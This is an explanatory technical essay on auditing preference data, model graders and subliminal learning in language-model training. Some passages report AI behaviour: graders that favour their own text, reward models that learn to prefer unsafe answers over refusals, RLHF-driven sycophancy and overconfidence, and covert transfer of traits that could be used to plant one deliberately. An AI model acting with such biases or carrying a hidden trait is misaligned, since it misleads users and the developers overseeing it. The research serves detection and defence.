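P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in word count)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, α is a constant, and β measures the effect of the feature. The word-count term holds length constant, so a feature doesn't get credit just for making answers longer.

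Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is easy to misread. The change is the difference between A's win rate when A has more of the feature and A's win rate when B does. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of +7 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 53.5% of the time and the other about 46.5%. The 65.5% from the count of lists would be a change of +31 points on this scale, although that count didn't hold length constant.

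The choice of 32 features is a judgement call. With 128, the researchers found 72 distinct, well-named features in Community Alignment, up from 24, but a larger share of the total was redundant and predictions across the seven datasets didn't improve. A developer can stay with 32 to predict labels but has good reason to try more when looking for a rare, dangerous default.

### How much the features explain

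Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict labels and comparing the result with a reward model trained on the full text. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features account for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

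The share varied widely around that average. It was 93% for LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) and 30% for HH-RLHF, the source of the finding about direct advice. Adding features probably wouldn't help much with HH-RLHF. A predictor that used all 1,536 numbers scored only 0.647, compared with 0.587 for the 32 features and 0.789 for the reward model, so most of the drop from the reward model's score occurs before the autoencoder step.

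The method misses some of what labellers reward because it uses only the two answers and ignores the prompt. Suppose half the askers mention that they are healthy and half that they are frail, and labellers choose the answer that gives the dose 90% of the time for the first group and 10% for the second. Overall, that answer wins half the time, so giving the dose will appear not to matter. When the researchers let their predictor consider how each answer relates to its prompt, its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Developers can also run the last step separately for different kinds of prompt, such as questions that mention an illness and questions that don't.

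A second check used information the method had not been given: the reasons that labellers in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the written reason matched any of the pair's active features. It found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. The features are therefore related to what labellers notice. But a third of the reasons matched even inactive features, and a reason could match a feature with the opposite preference, so "I liked the list" would count as a match for a feature about avoiding lists.

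Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also reviewed 47 features that predicted labels. By their median ratings, all 47 were clear and 41 would help someone understand the dataset.

### Defaults in public datasets

The table gives some of the largest or most revealing results from Movva and colleagues. Markdown is a set of symbols that chatbots use to produce headings, lists and bold text.

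| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs with this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
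| Community Alignment | Emphasises eco-friendly options | −34 | 13% |

The first two rows fit the paracetamol example, but the full list of HH-RLHF features gives a more mixed picture. Avoiding a generic "tell me more" had a gain of 4 points. Giving specific details, including targeted clarifying questions, had a gain of 6, and asking for clarification instead of giving substantive advice had a gain of 3. Labellers may have disliked vague questions more than questions in general, so a reply that asks about weight and liver disease might do better than the first row suggests.

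The penalty for uncertainty is more worrying. Labellers presumably wanted an answer where a good one was possible, but Movva and colleagues point out that a model could learn the simpler rule of never sounding unsure. They cite earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

On LMArena, people vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so someone who asks for explicit or harmful content is unlikely to vote for a refusal. The researchers read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that in most of them, a justified refusal had lost to an unsafe answer. Answers that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points, and this loss didn't change when the researchers removed every pair with an outright refusal.

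The eco-friendly answers lost largely because they were beside the point. When someone asked for help building a website, the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. When someone wanted an outfit for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Labellers' values probably had some effect too, since the size of the penalty varied with their politics and country.

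### Preferences a dataset can't measure

Community Alignment can show preferences about sustainability only because its answers differ on that subject. PRISM's answers differed more in manner and in whether the chatbot engaged at all, and its features reflect this. An informative answer gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment, and an answer that said only "yes" lost 32 points.

Both projects gave their labellers the same instruction, so the contrast probably comes from how each project produced its answers. PRISM sampled 21 models independently. Different models vary in style and in what they refuse, but they may well give similar advice on a career or a holiday. Community Alignment asked one model for answers reflecting diverse values, which kept the style fairly constant and made the content differ. PRISM's labellers may have held equally strong views about tradition or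 the environment, but they had few chances to express them.

Rare behaviour is hard to measure with independent sampling. If a model asks about weight in 2% of its answers, about 4% of pairs of independent answers will differ on this (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). If it asks in 0.1% of answers, about 0.2% of pairs will differ, or 20 in 10,000. Developers who want labellers to judge such questions should instruct the model to ask one in half of its answers.

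The developers can find this out before hiring anyone, because the autoencoder and the naming step don't need labels. If no feature about asking questions appears in the candidate answers for medical prompts, the developers are unlikely to learn much from the labels about when a chatbot should ask. Reading a sample of the answers is still sensible, since 32 features may be too few to include a rare one.

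### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one reward model. Movva and colleagues compared five such datasets by having a language model mark the same 12 features in 10,000 examples from each. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit users favoured answers that emphasised harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's labellers preferred answers that didn't.

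The datasets' conflict over dangerous requests matters more. On LMArena, refusals lose 31 points, so they win about 34.5% of the time. In HH-RLHF, answers that engage with violent or illegal requests lose 14 points, so refusals win about 57%. If a developer takes 60% of the relevant pairs from LMArena and 40% from HH-RLHF, refusals will win 0.6 × 34.5 + 0.4 × 57, or about 43.5%, of the mixture. With the proportions reversed, they will win 48%, and with enough HH-RLHF data they will win more than half. A developer who chose the proportions according to how much data was available may have set a policy on dangerous requests without noticing.

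A real reward model might do better than this calculation suggests, because the two datasets have different prompts and the model could learn to treat them differently. But Siththaranjan and colleagues' ordinary reward model became much worse at recognising harmful answers when they trained it on both halves of HH-RLHF, which gives some reason to doubt this. Comparing the features before mixing the datasets would at least show developers which disagreements they need to settle.

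### Asking a language model for the reasons

In other methods, researchers start without embeddings and ask a language model why someone might have made a choice. The best known is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model labels answers according to them. The inverse method starts with the labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them.

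A language model first sees individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that could explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then has the model judge which output each principle favors in every pair, counts how often those judgments match the real labels, and discards principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. The remaining principles that best match the labels form the constitution. The final test is whether a model given the constitution can reproduce labels it hasn't seen.

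The method can work with very little data. In one test, researchers reversed every label in 130 pairs from AlpacaEval, a public dataset of human choices, so that the right principles were ones the language model would normally reject. The method produced a constitution from 65 of the pairs, which raised the model's agreement with the reversed labels on the other 65 from 27% to 66%. With the original labels, a constitution brought no clear improvement, because the model already agreed with most of them.

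That result shows a weakness in using the method to find hidden assumptions. If the language model also assumes a healthy adult, it will choose the paracetamol dose without being told to, so a principle about direct answers won't improve its predictions. The method may still propose the principle, but its main test can't confirm that the principle matters. Findeis and colleagues say the test is most useful for preferences that the model doesn't already share. They also warn that quite different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well.

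Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with inverse constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each method per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse constitutional AI missed the preferences for unsafe answers and Markdown on LMArena. But it seems worth running both methods, because 21 of the principles still helped predict the labels when both sets were put into one regression. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight principles did, compared with four autoencoder features.

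*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that lets labellers correct what a program infers about their preferences. A language model reads unlabelled pairs of options, lists reasons for choosing each option, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The program finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches each dimension and learns a person's preferences along those directions only. After each choice, it can display what it has inferred in words, for the person to correct or remove.

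About 900 people tried this, half of them on moral dilemmas and half on films, making 20 choices each. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions improved predictions of each person's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The effect of letting people edit the inferences was less consistent:

| Type of edit | Further gain on dilemmas (points) | Further gain on films (points) |
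|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Move each inference to another level, from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 | +2.6 |

People preferred the summaries based on their edits in all four cases, including the one where editing didn't improve predictions, so their approval is weak evidence that a summary is correct. The method looks less promising for chatbots. Its 15 dimensions for chatbot answers captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test the chatbot dimensions on people.

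Even so, showing labellers an inference could be a good way to uncover an assumption. A labeller who reads "You prefer answers that don't ask about weight" may object that they would want an answer to ask about it if the patient were frail. That objection would be useful even if it didn't improve any predictions.

| Method | What it assumes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two count | Somebody can name the feature | There is a specific suspicion to check |
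| Sparse autoencoder | The difference between the embeddings contains the reason | There are thousands of pairs and no clear suspicion |
| Inverse constitutional AI | A language model can guess the reason from a labelled pair | There are few pairs, or developers want rules they can edit |
| Editing inferences in words | People recognise their own reasons when they read them | The labellers are still available |

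### What to do with a finding

A preference found in a dataset is not necessarily a fault. HH-RLHF's labellers marked down answers that helped with violent or illegal requests, and most developers would want to keep that preference.

When a preference is defensible but not obvious, developers can keep the labels and state the preference openly. For example, if they want the model to answer practical questions with short lists, they can say so in the labelling instructions and in the model's documentation, where outsiders can read it and object.

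Other preferences are right for some people or questions and wrong for others, so the model needs to take the person or question into account. Community Alignment's labellers strongly preferred lists overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. When the researchers let this one preference vary by labeller, using up to 16 conversations from each, predictions improved slightly, by at most 1.1%. This method lets developers personalise layout and leave political preferences alone, which is difficult with a reward model that learns everything about a user at once.

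Direct advice is also fine for some questions, such as film trivia, but risky for others, such as those about medicines, so developers should collect pairs of both kinds and include the asker's details in the prompt. Likewise, reversing the sustainability labels would teach a model to lecture people about the environment when they want an outfit. Adding prompts where the environment matters, such as a question about insulating a house, would let the model learn when to raise the subject.

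Relabelling makes more sense when the labels are wrong by the developers' own standard. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the relabelled data, then tested both on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). The paper reports this as a 37% gain, meaning percentage points. Accuracy on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

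This is an impressive result for swapping only 1,000 labels in a very large dataset, but the improved reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it. They also chose which labels to swap by the feature's value, without anyone reading each pair. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe answer is a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Many people would consider that harmless fiction and the refusal overcautious.

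Whoever decides to swap the labels also becomes a teacher with their own assumptions, so developers should record the rule they used, keep the original labels and have a second person read a sample of the swapped pairs. Under Coyne's scheme, developers who swap labels are treating labellers as an extension of their own judgement. That is reasonable for a safety policy but would be hard to justify if they had promised the labellers a say.

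### When everyone shares the preference

None of these methods shows why labellers chose as they did. Direct answers in HH-RLHF might have won because they were direct, or because the model that wrote them also wrote more clearly. This may not matter for predicting what a reward model will learn because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that had no influence on the labellers. But it matters for choosing a remedy, since new instructions about clarifying questions won't help if labellers were responding to clear writing. Developers can test for causes better with counterfactual pairs, in which they change one feature and leave the rest of the answer alone.

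A preference that everyone shares is harder to recognise as a default. In Community Alignment, concrete and practical answers gained 36 points over answers that turned the question into an ethical or philosophical one. That preference probably reflects quality in most cases, but if every labeller pictures a healthy adult, an answer that gives the paracetamol dose will also win consistently, and the analysis will show this as a strong preference for concrete, practical answers.

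Developers can still use the features to choose which pairs to test. They could repeat the pilot's test on the 100 medical pairs in which the direct answer has the strongest advantage. This would mean paying pharmacists to label each pair with and without a line saying that the asker weighs 34 kg or has liver disease.

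## When the teacher is another model

Paying pharmacists to relabel 100 medical pairs is affordable, but a large training run can need hundreds of thousands of labels, which models supply much more cheaply. Autorubric spent $12 on grading, which would have bought 24 human labels at $0.50 each. Models also write most of the demonstrations in current SFT datasets, according to Lambert.

A model grader can hide disagreement that human raters would reveal. Twenty people comparing the two paracetamol replies might split 12 to 8, and developers could at least see from the split that something is in dispute. A single model grader that assumes a healthy adult could choose the dose all 20 times. Repeating the comparison doesn't help much because the grader applies the same default each time. Even a grader that estimates a 60% chance that a typical person would prefer the dose will label every such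 pair the same way if it always picks the likelier answer. Distributional preference learning, which looks for conflicting labels, would then find none.

### Graders that favour familiar text

Model graders tend to prefer their own text, which researchers call self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and other models. They then fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it favoured its own summaries.

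A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate this from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check who is right. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. But when those models were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer anyway. Letting the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem. A program can't check most chatbot answers in this way, including whether a reply should have asked about weight.

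A grader can be biased towards text it didn't write. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained students on text from one model and had a related model grade them. The two were either the same model, one fine-tuned from the other, or members of the same family. Graders tended to favour students trained on text from a related model, though the bias was weaker when the two models only shared a family. If a developer uses the same model to write the demonstrations and grade the student, a rising score may mean only that the student has come to resemble the grader.

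### Style, skill and borrowed labels

Students pick up a teacher's manner more easily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But targeted tests showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had learned to sound confident and well organised, but their facts were no more reliable. The museum example from the section on demonstrations suggests why, since the manner appears in every training example and each fact in only one.

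That result is old and the models were small. Skill can transfer when the data cover the task thoroughly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step reasoning from a larger model. A student with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. Developers should still be wary of ratings that reward polish, because a student acquires polish first.

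Data that developers bought as human work may also come partly from a model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated, from a text classifier and keystroke records, that 33–46% of them had used a language model. A follow-up from the same year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the figure at around 30% when workers had no instructions about model use. Asking workers not to use models and disabling copy and paste cut it by about half. The model-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another. These estimates cover one writing task, and a labeller who only clicks on the better reply leaves even less evidence of model use. If 30 of 100 labellers paste both paracetamol replies into the same chatbot and submit its choice, the developers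 get 70 people's judgements and one model's default counted 30 times.

### Traits hidden in numbers

All the inheritance so far is visible to somebody who reads the data closely. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind that isn't, and named it subliminal learning. A student acquires a trait from a teacher's data although the data never mention it. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This is the teacher.
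2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of these lists, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which students based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, named cats 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for the original model. The results varied a lot, with a 95% interval of 49% to 86% over six runs.

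In case the numbers contained a code, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives, Blank and colleagues used another language model to flag such associations and removed what it flagged. Cloud and colleagues had already found that language models couldn't identify the animal from the data. Training on numbers might also change a model's favourite animal for unrelated reasons, so researchers need a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. In Blank and colleagues' control students, the internal changes barely resembled those that a prompt about an animal produces.

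The effect largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the 7B teacher's numbers, the rate for cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. They also tested cats, dogs and tigers with Qwen teaching OLMo, an unrelated open model, and with OLMo teaching Qwen. Four of the six students ended below their original rate, and the largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

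Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start out as identical models, and the teacher takes a small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject, that step can't move it away from the teacher overall and will generally bring it closer.

In a toy model with two adjustable weights, a and b, the liking for cats is a and the liking for the number 7 is 2a + b. The teacher's training raises a by 0.1, so its liking for 7 rises by 0.2. A student trained only to match that 0.2 adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the liking for 7, raising a by 0.08 and b by 0.04. The student's liking for cats therefore rises by 0.08, though nobody trained it on cats. If its liking for 7 were b − 2a instead, the same training would lower a by 0.08.

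The theorem guarantees the direction in which the student moves, but the movement could be too small to notice. It also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the teacher in the cat experiment has the student's original weights and an extra prompt. An experiment with small image networks matches the theorem most clearly. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy three extra outputs that had no meaning. The student went on to recognise more than half of the digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

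### Four accounts of the effect

Researchers agree that the cat experiment works in some settings but disagree about why it works and how much it matters elsewhere. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut in fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues think the student copies a single internal direction from the teacher. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, argue that the teacher's prompt can always be identified from the data, but that only some students can absorb it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, study what else changes in the student besides the teacher's own trait.

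| Study | Models | How the students learned | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA at many ranks, full fine-tuning | Favourite animals, trees and bands |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3-4B, with some tests on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B | Mostly LoRA at rank 8, some full fine-tuning | Animals, love, haiku, pirate speech |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA at rank 8, or the embedding matrix alone | Cats, dogs, eagles, owls |
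| Zhao and Zhong | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B | LoRA at rank 8 | 30 each of animals, cities and colours, plus trees on one model |

### Does it depend on LoRA?

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

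where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The rank, r, limits how complicated the change can be. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 have only 64,000 between them.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer usually rose and then fell as the rank increased. These are some of their figures for Qwen, as percentages of answers that name the animal.

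| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B showed almost none at any rank. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Students trained under Qwen's default prompt named cats 39.0% of the time under the same prompt, 2.6% with an empty one, and 1.0% under a prompt calling the model ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA's settings. Developers could also take the prompt result as a warning that a student might pass a test under one system prompt and show the trait under another.

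Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried, but later work has found some. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested two optimisers, which are rules for turning errors into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the error, and AdamW also rescales the step for each weight separately. Under full fine-tuning, AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates (the rate sets the size of each step). SGD produced some, though less than with LoRA. The paper also reports that Feng (2026) got transfer from full fine-tuning by using far more than 10,000 examples.

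Studies disagree about whether the effect depends on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that SGD blocked it even with LoRA, and concluded that language models need an optimiser like AdamW to show it. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as AdamW, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result with the same settings. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* offers a likely reason for the disagreement, since SGD worked in its LoRA tests only at a learning rate several hundred times higher than AdamW's.

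Some of the conflict may also come from how researchers measure the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL students on 100,000 number sequences and measured how much the probability of the trait answer rose, instead of counting answers. The average gain was 3.87 nats (natural-log units) at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, or roughly 48-fold and 31-fold increases in probability. A 48-fold rise from 0.0001% is still only 0.0048%, or about one answer in 21,000, so a count of 5,000 answers could easily miss it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation, since Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect when they counted its answers, while Zhao and Zhong found clear structure in its probabilities. But measurement can't explain the whole conflict, because the fully fine-tuned cat students in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also generated cats more often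 than the original model did.

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the effect isn't a LoRA artefact. They trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each piece of text into numbers as it enters the model. This method doesn't use LoRA, yet it produced stronger transfer than the usual recipe, including in both Llama models. LoRA at a suitable rank therefore makes the effect easy to see in these small models, but isn't necessary for it. What happens in the full-scale training of a commercial model remains unknown. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

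### What passes to the student

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compute a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under the cat prompt. Adding this vector to an ordinary model's activations makes it name cats more often, even with no prompt. Blank and colleagues argue that the numbers the teacher generates carry traces of the vector, and that the student learns to add something similar on its own.

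To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, and the trait mostly failed to pass on. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the trait passed on. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed over half of the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, those whose vectors worked best on the original Qwen model tended to transfer best (a correlation of 0.75), and the four whose vectors did nothing, including giraffes and frogs, didn't transfer.

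This is good causal evidence, but it leaves part of the effect unexplained, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't cover the digit networks, where the student learned nothing from a change equivalent to adding a fixed vector.

On average, no other prompt predicts a teacher's answers better than the one it actually had, so Hu and colleagues search for the prompt that best predicts the numbers. Their method, SALVE, first finds a string of artificial "words" that predicts them well. It then has the same model translate the string into English, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. For the number lists, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One result began "You are a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". A language model that proposed prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores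 of earlier attempts never identified the animal in 20 runs.

SALVE also identified the animal from data that had left the student unchanged, so the data must have contained that information. A student that shows no trait is therefore poor evidence that its data are clean. The method was much less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a prompt, presumably because a sentence can't capture everything that a change in activations does. A real grader's default may not come from a prompt either.

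Zhao and Zhong show that looking only for the teacher's own trait can miss the main change. In one test, a teacher prompted to love vermilion raised its student's log-probability by 0.16 nats for vermilion, 6.21 for scarlet and 10.89 for red. Across 900 combinations of trait and setting, another trait gained more than the teacher's in 678, or 75%. Because each trait had 29 competitors, chance would produce that result 97% of the time, so the teacher's trait came first more than seven times as often as chance would predict. The gains were also concentrated among closely related traits. By analogy, a teacher with a strong habit of giving doses immediately might produce a student that is generally less inclined to ask questions, though nobody has tested that.

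### An experiment that would settle more of it

The studies differ in too many ways to decide between them. A better test would use one set of teacher data and train students with LoRA at several ranks, by full fine-tuning, and by training only the embedding matrix, in each case with both optimisers and with 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Each combination would need its own learning-rate search, a control student with a neutral teacher, and both measures of the trait. If full fine-tuning still showed no sign of the trait on either measure, Nief and colleagues would be largely right about language models.

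*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses part of this design. It searches learning rates separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, and excludes students whose answers become incoherent. It reports the learning rate that gives the strongest transfer, which suits a study of whether transfer can happen but would exaggerate how often it happens.

Testing the steering-vector account requires a different intervention. Researchers could repeat the training of a fully fine-tuned student that acquired the trait, but prevent any change along the vector. If the new student named cats as often as the original, something other than the vector must have transmitted the trait.

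### Keeping track of model teachers

Developers don't have to wait for an answer, because the sensible precautions also help against self-preference and copied style.

Developers should record which model wrote, rewrote, selected or graded each item, along with its version, base model and system prompt. Rewriting matters because Blank and colleagues, following earlier work, passed a liking for tigers to a student model through a teacher that only paraphrased existing instructions and answers. Selection matters too. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model with a prompt about flattery to pick 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000 existing ones, and training on those pairs made the OLMo model and four unrelated models more sycophantic. Data suppliers should have to say whether their labellers may use chatbots, and which ones.

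The writer, the grader and the student should come from unrelated base models where possible. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), for example, used a Llama model in its own checks to judge students based on Qwen, Gemma and Ministral. This rule is hardest to follow when developers train a new version of a model on an older version's outputs, which is also when the teacher and student are most likely to share weights. Using unrelated models lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, as the flattery experiment shows. It also does nothing about a default that every model has. In Wang and Suresh's audit, for example, all seven models leaned towards American rules in English.

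Comparing two graders on the same sample takes little effort. Suppose 400 pairs each contain one answer by model A and one by model B. Grader A picks model A's answer 62% of the time, and grader B picks it 45% of the time. Both graders judged the same pairs, so differences in answer quality can't explain the 17-point gap. The graders must disagree on at least 68 pairs, and people with relevant knowledge can label those. If they mostly side with grader B, the developers should stop relying on grader A for this kind of question. Since two graders can share an assumption, the developers should also have people label some pairs on which the graders agree, preferably with the asker's weight or country changed.

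Finally, passing a keyword filter doesn't prove that a trait is absent, since the number lists passed every such filter. More elaborate filters estimate how much each piece of text contributed to the trait, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that they don't reliably work. Training on the text ranked least influential sometimes transmitted the trait as well as training on a random selection did. Someone could also plant a trait deliberately this way, so the origin of data matters even when the content looks harmless. If a model teacher's data are too useful to discard, developers can train a small student on them and a control student on an unrelated model's answers to the same prompts, then compare the two students under several system prompts.

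## How a mild labelling habit becomes a strong model habit

Whether people or models supply the labels, training can turn a slight preference in the data into something the finished model does almost every time. Lists make a convenient example. When only one of two answers had a list, the labellers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample chose it 65.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry score gap that predicts this is modest:

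ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64

In reinforcement learning, the policy earns 0.64 extra points whenever it uses a list, but pays a penalty of strength b for moving away from its starting behaviour. If it used lists in a share q of its answers at the start, training looks for the new share, p, that maximises

0.64 × p − b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if p equals q. At the maximum, the slope of the whole expression is zero, which gives

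p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(0.64/b)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.64/b).

| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Lists, starting from 2% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 4% | 32% | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 7% | 47% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 33% | 86% | 96% |
| 0.1 | about 600 | 93% | 99% | 99.8% |

If the penalty strength b is 1 and the policy starts with lists in half its answers, it ends up using them exactly as often as labellers chose them, which is two-thirds of the time. With a weaker penalty it uses them much more often than that, because a list scores higher every time and the policy gains nothing by matching the third of choices that went against lists.

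The effect of b depends on the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every score by a number c has the same effect as dividing b by c. Developers who double the scores for technical convenience therefore effectively halve the penalty.

The preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF is much weaker, at about 53.5% to 46.5%, a gap of 0.14 in log-odds. With b at 0.1, that still multiplies the odds of direct advice by four. A model that asked clarifying questions in 20% of its answers before training would ask them in about 6% afterwards.

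Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the policy write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If the policy uses lists 20% of the time and lists always score higher, the best of 16 answers will have a list 97% of the time. The size of the gap in scores doesn't matter here, so a 51% preference would have the same effect as a 65.5% one.

### When the formula goes wrong

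The calculation assumes that every list adds the same 0.64 points to an answer's score and that answers are otherwise equal. Real scores vary, and this can reverse the result. Suppose every answer with a list scores 1, nine in ten prose answers score 0, and the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Labellers would choose the list in 67% of comparisons, about as often as in the real data. With a very strong penalty (b = 10), training raises the share of lists from 20% to 21%. With b = 1, the share falls to 19%, and with b = 0.1, lists almost disappear because the policy concentrates on the excellent prose.

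*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that stronger optimisation makes any behaviour more common if that behaviour is overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. A count of labels estimates the behaviour's average advantage, which isn't enough to predict whether it will become more common.

The starting rate matters too. Under weak training, the share of lists changes by roughly q(1 − q) × 0.64/b, so a habit the model almost never shows will barely grow. But when the penalty is small, even a rare habit can grow substantially, as the 2% column in the table shows.

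The formula also describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach, and assumes that the reward model has learned the labellers' preference accurately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* traces a shift in labellers' choices through the same stages and notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity and the training procedure. It does not measure the size of the effect in real systems. The arithmetic is therefore best used to decide which habits to test.

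### Familiar text and lost variety

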